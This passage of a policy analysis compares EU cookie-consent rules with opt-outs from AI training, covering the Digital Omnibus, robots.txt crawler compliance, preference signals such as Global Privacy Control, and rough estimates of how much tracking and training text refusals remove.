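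AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, raise the same problem with private messages. If someone connects an agent to their email, it can read what friends and colleagues have written to them. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on such messages. The Commission told them that this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. An opt-out would have been little use to the senders, who are unlikely to know that an agent is reading their messages.

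People whose names a crawler copies from public websites are in a similar position. In its draft guidelines for public consultation, the EDPB acknowledges that scraping often happens without people's knowledge. A company may not have to inform them individually if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. But the EDPB suggests that companies exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. If regulators insist on this, a website's refusal could protect the people named on its pages, even if the owner only wanted to protect copyright.

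### Protection for people who do nothing

LinkedIn told the Irish authority in March 2025 that it wanted to start training its own models on European members' data in November. In response to the authority's concerns, LinkedIn clarified its notice about the opt-out and made other changes that didn't depend on members opting out. It reduced the types of data it would use and the period they came from, improved its measures for excluding members under 18, and added filters to avoid sensitive material on certain pages and groups, such as trade union content.

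These limits may protect more people than the opt-out does, because they cover members who ignored the notice. The formula for *R* leaves them out, since it only counts what individual refusals remove. They resemble what Solove and Hartzog want, except that LinkedIn agreed to them in talks with a regulator and no law specifies them. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this kind of supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Such supervision can change a product before launch, whereas the complaint about ORF.at's banner took three years. But outsiders can't easily check what a company has agreed to, and the authority did not approve LinkedIn's training.

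### Account settings for chats and posts

Chatbot users can usually refuse through a setting. At the end of 2025, these were the rules for adults with personal accounts at four large companies:

| Company | Data used for training | If the user did nothing | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Chats | Training allowed | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Anthropic (Claude) | New and resumed chats | Users had to choose, with the switch preset to allow training | Turn the switch off, then or later |
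| Google (Gemini app) | Chats and some uploaded files | Training allowed | Turn off the setting that saves activity |
| LinkedIn | Profile details and public posts, but not private messages | Training allowed | Turn off "Data for Generative AI Improvement" |

By default, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not train on business customers' chats. A company that buys thousands of accounts can demand this, but an individual user gets the standard terms.

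Before August 2025, Anthropic did not train on personal users' chats without their permission. That month it asked them to decide whether to allow this, and they had to answer by 8 October to keep using Claude. The window had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch that was already on. This looks much like the pre-ticked boxes on old cookie notices, where most people pressed the button without changing anything. However, the ban on pre-ticked boxes applies only when a company relies on consent, not when it relies on legitimate interest.

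Google users who turned off the activity setting to refuse AI training also lost their saved chat history, which made refusal less attractive. Some who left it on may have wanted to keep their history and either not minded the training or not known about it.

An opt-out setting for AI training is easier to use than most cookie notices, because the user chooses once per service instead of once per website. But nobody outside the company can see which chats it uses for training.

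### The missing number

The Irish authority's accounts of the Meta and LinkedIn cases don't include the number of people who objected, so *r*, the refused share, is unknown in the two cases the regulator has described in most detail.

An opt-out counts everyone who doesn't object the same way, whether they read Meta's notification and didn't mind, swiped it away unread, or gave up halfway through the form. If 5% of users objected, that could reflect what people want or only how many noticed the notification. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know how many users opened the notification, reached the form and submitted it. It would also need to know the share of posts that objectors wrote, because a few very active users may account for much of the text.

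The closest available figure for the rate of objection is probably the 10% of AudioSparx members who opted out of the music library's training deal. Those members were musicians with income at stake and an existing relationship with the library, so their opt-out rate is a poor guide to how many Facebook users object. The Irish data protection authority already requires Meta and LinkedIn to report on their safeguards, and it could also ask them how many users have objected.

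### One bill for cookies and AI

*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as a way to cut the cost of complying with EU digital law, promising savings of €5 billion by 2029. The proposal's data part would change the rules on both cookies and AI training. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026.

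| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for AI training | Legitimate interest (Article 88c) | Legitimate interest (Article 88bis) |
| Right to object to AI training | Unconditional | The existing right under Article 21 of the GDPR |
| Cookie rules | Move to the GDPR | Stay in the ePrivacy Directive |
| Choice set in the browser | Websites must respect it, with an exception for media | No such duty |
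| Wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |

The Council's April draft rejected the Commission's article on legitimate interest for AI. The September draft mentioned legitimate interest for AI only in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not itself a binding rule. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that this did not give businesses enough certainty. The October text put the rule back into an article. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that some countries had pushed for a right to object and that the last compromise added one.

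The right to object in the Council's article is weaker than the one the Commission proposed, because people still have to give grounds. Meta's 2025 form already went further, so a company could offer less than Meta did and still comply with the article. The company would also have to pass the balancing test, and an unconditional opt-out would help it do so.

A separate change could exempt some training data from objections. The Council wants a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace details that identify a person. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people it describes. An AI developer that bought a pseudonymised dataset might then have no duty to handle objections. The data would become personal again if the developer passed it to someone who could identify those people.

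### What would change for cookies

Websites would still need consent to track people across sites. The Council's version would raise the number of exceptions to the consent rule from two to six, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The four additions, with the conditions that Cornelißen describes, are:

- **A site's own visitor statistics.** The figures must be anonymous and combined, and the site may not share them or link them with outside data.
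- **Audience measurement for media services.** The data must be pseudonymised and can't be used to follow people beyond the service.
- **Security** of the service or the user's device.
- **Measuring contextual advertising.** This covers advertisements that match the page and not the reader's profile.

A site that only counts its visitors could then remove its banner. Some cookies that researchers now record as violations would become legal. Bouhoula's team, for instance, counted analytics cookies that stayed after a refusal. The exception would not cover an analytics company that uses the data for its own purposes, so the effect would depend on which service a site uses and how the owner has set it up. Later studies could therefore find fewer violations even if sites collect just as much data.

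Refusing would take one click. With a four-month wait before the site could ask again, a regular visitor could be asked the same question up to three times a year, compared with twice under the Commission's proposal. Sites normally remember a refusal by storing a cookie, so visitors who delete their cookies would probably be asked again sooner.

The Commission's browser signal would have removed many of these questions. Websites would have had 24 months to start respecting it and large browser makers 48 months to build it in, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. The European Parliament tried to make a similar signal binding in the late 2010s but failed against strong industry resistance, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*.

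Even the Council's smaller changes to the cookie rules would take time, because they are in a directive that member states would have 24 months to write into national law. If the EU adopted the bill in late 2027, some countries might not apply the new cookie rules until late 2029. The AI article is in the GDPR, so companies could rely on it without waiting for national laws.

### Arguments for and against

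Supporters of the AI article mainly want legal certainty. The Brussels think tank CERRE argues in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that uncertainty about the legal ground has held back AI development in Europe. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the Council's changes would reduce compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation", White reports. Aura Salla, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the bill, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

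The new article would give companies less legal certainty than it appears to. Companies already train on the basis of legitimate interest, and the Cologne court let Meta do so without the article. If the balancing test remains, companies still won't know in advance whether they pass it. The article would mainly settle whether training needs consent in principle, which would most help companies without Meta's legal budget.

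noyb thinks the article would go much further. It reads the text as automatically assuming that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses data "in the context of AI", a phrase that could cover almost any product. Cornelißen disagrees, because the article refers to the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interest, and that rule includes the balancing test. His reading fits the structure of the text better. But noyb has a point about practice, since a regulator may find it harder to call a particular use unlawful after lawmakers have approved the general idea.

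noyb also argues that the change would help American companies more than European ones, because they hold far more data and have more money to use it. Salla shares some of this concern. She would prefer European data to stay with European companies, and wants American companies to at least have to pay for it.

Several governments also objected. Ströbele Romero writes that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify any use of real personal data. Kitson (2026) reports in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting companies use personal data for AI without consent. The survey was small and covered one industry, but its respondents would have to apply the rules and are not obvious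 opponents of business.

Opponents of the browser signal also gave economic reasons. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany and France warned the signal could harm European businesses. Germany thought three months was long enough to wait before asking for consent again. It voted against the final Council text along with Austria and Estonia, but its main complaints were about trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not weak privacy protections. Researchers from many European universities had supported the signal in an open letter, arguing that the current consent system fails the people it should protect.

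The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Salla's fellow negotiator, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, has said she will not compromise on data protection. In early October the two were working through more than 1,500 proposed amendments.

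## How far the cookie record applies to AI training

The cookie record is useful for predicting how defaults affect AI opt-outs, but a poor guide to how well AI companies will obey them. By a rough calculation, cookie refusals remove about a quarter of the tracking that European websites would otherwise do, while website opt-outs remove about 2% of the text that AI developers would otherwise collect. Most of the gap comes from the opposite defaults. The AI figure also depends on a guess about copies, but the gap remains whatever value is used.

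Preference signals are a closer precedent for robots.txt than cookie notices are. Like robots.txt, they reach every recipient automatically, while a visitor has to answer cookie notices by hand, one site at a time. Three well-known preference signals have been tried on the web since the 1990s.

### P3P, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

With the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), the website sent the signal by publishing its privacy policy in a machine-readable form, and the browser compared the policy with preferences the user had set. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) traces P3P from a prototype that US regulators saw in 1997 to a 2002 World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. Sites didn't have to take part, and the standard set no penalty for publishing a false policy.

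Almost 20,000 websites used P3P in 2010, but only Microsoft's browser supported it fully. That browser accepted all cookies from sites whose P3P code was faulty, so sites could use faulty code to keep their cookies from being blocked. Researchers found one faulty example from a Microsoft support page, including its typo, on 2,756 sites. Microsoft dropped P3P in 2016.

Do Not Track, which dates from 2009, was simpler. The browser added one value to every request to tell the site and its trackers that the user didn't want to be tracked. Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and Google built it into their browsers, and in 2011 Mozilla reported that 17% of American Firefox users had turned it on. But only nine companies publicly said they supported it. A California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but not to obey it (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, *An Overview of the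 History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, 2026).

Advertisers and privacy groups spent years at the W3C trying to agree on what Do Not Track should mean. The advertising industry withdrew after Microsoft announced that its browser would send the signal by default, and the W3C closed the group in 2019. A Berlin court later ordered LinkedIn to respect the signal, but *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2024) leaves open whether that ruling is an outlier.

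Global Privacy Control, first published as a draft in October 2020, is technically almost the same thing, but California law gives it legal force. Under the rules in *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, a business that sells or shares personal data must treat the signal as a valid request to stop, even if a setting on its own site allows the sale. According to Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Colorado and Connecticut also enforce the signal, and California will require every browser to offer it from 2027.

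The duty is narrower than European cookie consent. It covers passing data on for money or some other benefit, or for targeted advertising across sites. A site can still collect data for itself and send data to contractors that promise not to use it for their own business.

### Whether legal force made the difference

Far more websites respond to Global Privacy Control than ever responded to Do Not Track. A site that responds usually changes a stored string, much like the one behind European cookie notices, to show that the visitor has opted out. Researchers can read that string:

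| Date | Sites measured | Share that respected the signal |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sites with a "Do Not Sell" link | 12% |
| December 2023 | 3,226 sites that sell or share data and store a privacy string | 44% |
| April 2024 | 3,566 sites of the same kind | 45% |
| August 2025 | 1,310 sites using an older industry string | 47% |

The middle two rows come from *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The 12% comes from an earlier study that paper cites. The percentage rose after 2022, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the earlier study used a different method. The last row comes from *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026). All these percentages overstate compliance across the web as a whole, because only about a third of the sites that sell or share data stored any privacy string in the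 2023 and 2024 measurements.

The timing suggests that enforcement mattered more than the rule. In February 2021, a month after California began to require compliance, Hils and colleagues found the signal in use on six of the 100,000 most popular websites. In August 2022 the state announced a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora over the signal, and compliance was 44% at the next measurement, 16 months later. It has barely changed since. But most of the later cases, including those against Disney and the retailer Tractor Supply, came after the August 2025 measurement, so the table wouldn't show any effect they had.

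Recording an opt-out also rarely stops data collection entirely. Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular websites from California in late 2025, with and without opting out. Only 5–7% of the sites that had loaded tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit) stopped loading them entirely after an opt-out. Around six in ten loaded fewer, and about a third loaded as many or more. About 83% of the advertisers in the data never received a consent string, so they could not act on one.

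A March 2026 audit by the privacy company webXray looks worse still, with advertising cookies found on 55% of more than 7,000 sites despite the signal, PPC Land reported. According to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026), the audit reported tracking by Google in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google said this misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needed some of the cookies for operational purposes. I wouldn't read any of these percentages as a count of violations, because California law doesn't forbid the cookies themselves and outsiders can't see the contracts that would make a transfer lawful.

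Legal force got about half of the measured sites to acknowledge a refusal, far more than voluntary signals ever did. It has done much less to keep data from reaching advertisers.

Companies also adopt some signals that no law requires. By February 2021, for example, 684 companies had signed up to receive the string that IAB Europe designed for cookie consent. Hils and colleagues attribute this to advertising companies wanting to receive a "yes", which gives them a legal basis for using data. The same companies would rather not receive a "no".

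In the test by Liu and colleagues, four of the five AI training crawlers that visited obeyed robots.txt with nobody forcing them to, although on this reasoning AI developers should have resisted it, since a robots.txt refusal is a "no". One likely reason is habit. Search engines came to respect robots.txt because they and the sites needed each other, a relationship that Nottingham and Krishnan call symbiotic and that several workshop participants thought AI training lacked. According to Cloudflare's figures in *terms.txt*, in mid-2026 Google's crawler fetched about five pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI's crawlers several hundred, and Anthropic's somewhat under 2,000. Visits from apps often go uncounted, which inflates these ratios, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers. Still, the habit may not last when AI developers get most of the benefit.

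Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default, which let advertisers argue that the signal didn't reflect what the user wanted. AI developers could argue the same about the refusals that Shoptet presets for its shops. California settles this in advance by requiring the browser or tool to make clear that using the signal opts the person out, and requiring the business to then obey it. A similar EU rule for website platforms would remove much of the doubt about preset reservations.

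### Cookies and AI training compared

A website operator can refuse AI training once, while someone refusing cookies has to keep answering notices. Hils and colleagues estimate that people had spent at least 2,500 years since 2018 answering notices from one consent platform, Quantcast. The AI choice is therefore easier for operators to use and more likely to work. It is less likely to work for a photographer or forum user whose work is on someone else's site, because the operator makes the choice, whereas a cookie notice at least lets the person whose data would be collected decide.

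The legal default is the main reason AI opt-outs are less likely to work. A European visitor who ignores a cookie notice is treated as having refused, but the text and data mining rule treats silence as agreement, even from a website owner who has never heard of AI crawlers. Nottingham and Krishnan report a concern that this makes the opt-out system "stickier", because it makes available everything people published before they knew language models existed.

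AI opt-outs have an advantage over cookie consent because fewer companies have to obey them. A regulator would need to contact only seven major AI operators, while the consent framework for cookies already had 684 recipients in 2021. This advantage shrinks as smaller developers build models from public datasets, and it already doesn't hold for the add-on apps in ChatGPT's store, most of which never checked robots.txt.

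AI opt-outs also benefit from timing, because a crawler that follows the rules reads robots.txt before it takes a page. On many websites, the consent software is one of dozens of things the page loads, so a tracker may start before the software can signal whether the user has consented. Global Privacy Control avoids this because the browser sends it with the first request. On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed requiring businesses to honour it before they load tracking code used to sell or share data.

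Opt-outs from AI training are less likely to work than cookie refusals because breaches are harder to detect. Any researcher can check a newspaper's page for trackers, but only the newspaper can read its server logs, so researchers testing crawlers have to build their own websites and wait for crawlers to visit. *terms.txt* proposes signed requests and receipts, which would prove who took a page and for what stated purpose, but its author, Chowdhury, concedes that no such protocol can stop a company from training on a page it has received.

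Deletion is also less effective for AI training than for cookies. Withdrawing cookie consent may leave old data behind, but browsing records lose value to advertisers fairly quickly, and clearing the browser's cookies breaks the link between those records and future visits. A ten-year-old article can be as useful for training as a new one, and opting out after a model is trained doesn't remove the article from it.

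Copies of a work weaken AI opt-outs, a problem with no close equivalent for cookies. If no tracker records a reader's visit to an article, nobody but the newspaper and her internet provider has a record of it. A tracking company would have to detect the same visit by other means, such as fingerprinting. The article, however, may exist in several places, and an opt-out that covers one copy may not stop a crawler from collecting another.

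### The formula for cookies

The formula is R = c × r × h × (1 − s). For cookies, the unit is contact between a visitor's browser and a tracker on popular websites in Europe, and the starting point is a visitor who accepts everything.

Nobody has measured *c*, the share of tracking under a working choice, separately from *h*, the share of refusals that recipients honour. Comparing loads of the same page with and without accepting cookies measures only their product. In the French test by Prasad and colleagues, tracking domains fell from 33.9 to 9.3 when the visitor didn't accept, so c × h is about 0.73. This estimate treats clicking "refuse" as equivalent to not answering, an assumption that overstated websites' compliance in 2019 and 2020.

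The refused share, *r*, was 0.36 for the neutral notice in the American experiment, if closing the notice counts as refusing. Nobody has measured *s*, the share of data recovered by other means. I assume it is 0.1 because few websites used recognisable fingerprinting code in 2020.

R = 0.73 × 0.36 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.24

Refusals would therefore remove about 24% of tracking. With the weaker compliance of 2019 and 2020, when refusing removed 27–29%, they would remove about 9%. If closing the notice counted as acceptance instead of refusal, as it normally does in the United States, *r* would fall to 0.14 and *R* would also be about 9%.

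### The formula for AI opt-outs

For AI, the unit is text that would otherwise enter a new training set. I set *c* at 1 because nearly all website operators can publish a refusal somehow, but this assumption holds only for them. For *r*, the best figure is 4.3%, the share of sites that opted out in Lawenda's random sample of Slovak domains. I set *h* at 0.8 because four of the five training crawlers complied, though this is a share of crawlers, not of text. There is no measurement of *s*, so I assume 0.5, meaning that half of the refused text turns up elsewhere.

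R = 1 × 0.043 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.017

Website opt-outs would remove about 1.7% of the text. They would remove only 3.4% even if no other copies of the refused text existed, and 0.3% if developers found 90% of it elsewhere. These estimates may be too high, because many opt-outs name only one company's crawlers.

The cookie result is about 14 times as large. The refused share accounts for a factor of about eight, and the assumed difference in copies accounts for most of the rest. Compliance has little effect on the comparison because it is 0.8 for crawlers and 0.73 for cookies. If AI opt-outs had the same refused share as cookies, they would remove about 14% of the text.

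Counting every site equally is misleading, though, because developers collect text, not websites. *terms.txt* reports that Longpre and colleagues found that by April 2024, refusals in robots.txt covered more than 5% of the text in three large training sets, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. The next table uses these shares in the formula, changes the platform default, and keeps the other factors the same.

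| Version of the AI calculation | *r* | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Slovak random sample, all sites equal | 0.043 | 1.7% |
| Weighted by text, all sources | 0.05 | 2% |
| Weighted by text, best-maintained sources | 0.25 | 10% |
| Czech list, with Shoptet's preset refusal | 0.038 | 1.5% |
| Czech list, if Shoptet preset permission instead | 0.008 | 0.3% |
| Every platform presets a refusal | 0.60–0.95 | 24–38% |

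Weighting opt-outs by text makes little difference across all sources but a large difference among the sites developers probably value most. A developer who wants well-edited, up-to-date text loses perhaps a tenth of it to opt-outs, while one who mainly wants quantity loses very little. The text figures are more than two years old and may well be higher now.

The default matters even more. If one Czech software company changed one setting and its shop owners kept the change, the national result would fall by nearly four-fifths. If every platform refused AI training by default, and owners kept that setting as often as Shoptet and IdoSell customers keep theirs, AI opt-outs would reduce the text available for training at least as much as cookie refusals reduce tracking.

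That last row is the least realistic, because it assumes that developers would behave as they do now. They lose little by obeying when only 1.7% of text is at stake. If most websites refused, developers would have strong reasons to search for copies, turn to archives, or argue in court that a preset isn't an express reservation. Similarly, the advertising industry tolerated Do Not Track talks until it seemed likely that the signal would be turned on by default for millions of people.

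### What the results can bear

Each calculation combines factors from different samples, so neither result is an estimate for any real country. The cookie result combines French visits to popular websites with the clicks of 563 Americans. The AI result combines Slovak domains with crawlers that visited two small test sites, and its text-weighted versions rely on robots.txt rules from April 2024.

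Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are independent, which they aren't. Large newspapers refuse AI crawlers more often than small shops do, but other sites copy and quote newspapers more. If 80% of the refused text from the best-maintained sources were available elsewhere, instead of the assumed half, the result for those sources would fall from 10% to 4%. Similarly, the people most likely to refuse cookies may use browsers that already block trackers, in which case their refusals prevent less tracking than average.

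*R* also leaves out the roughly one-tenth of trackers that website owners removed rather than ask for consent. An opt-out for AI training gives developers no such reason to collect less, because they can start without asking anyone.
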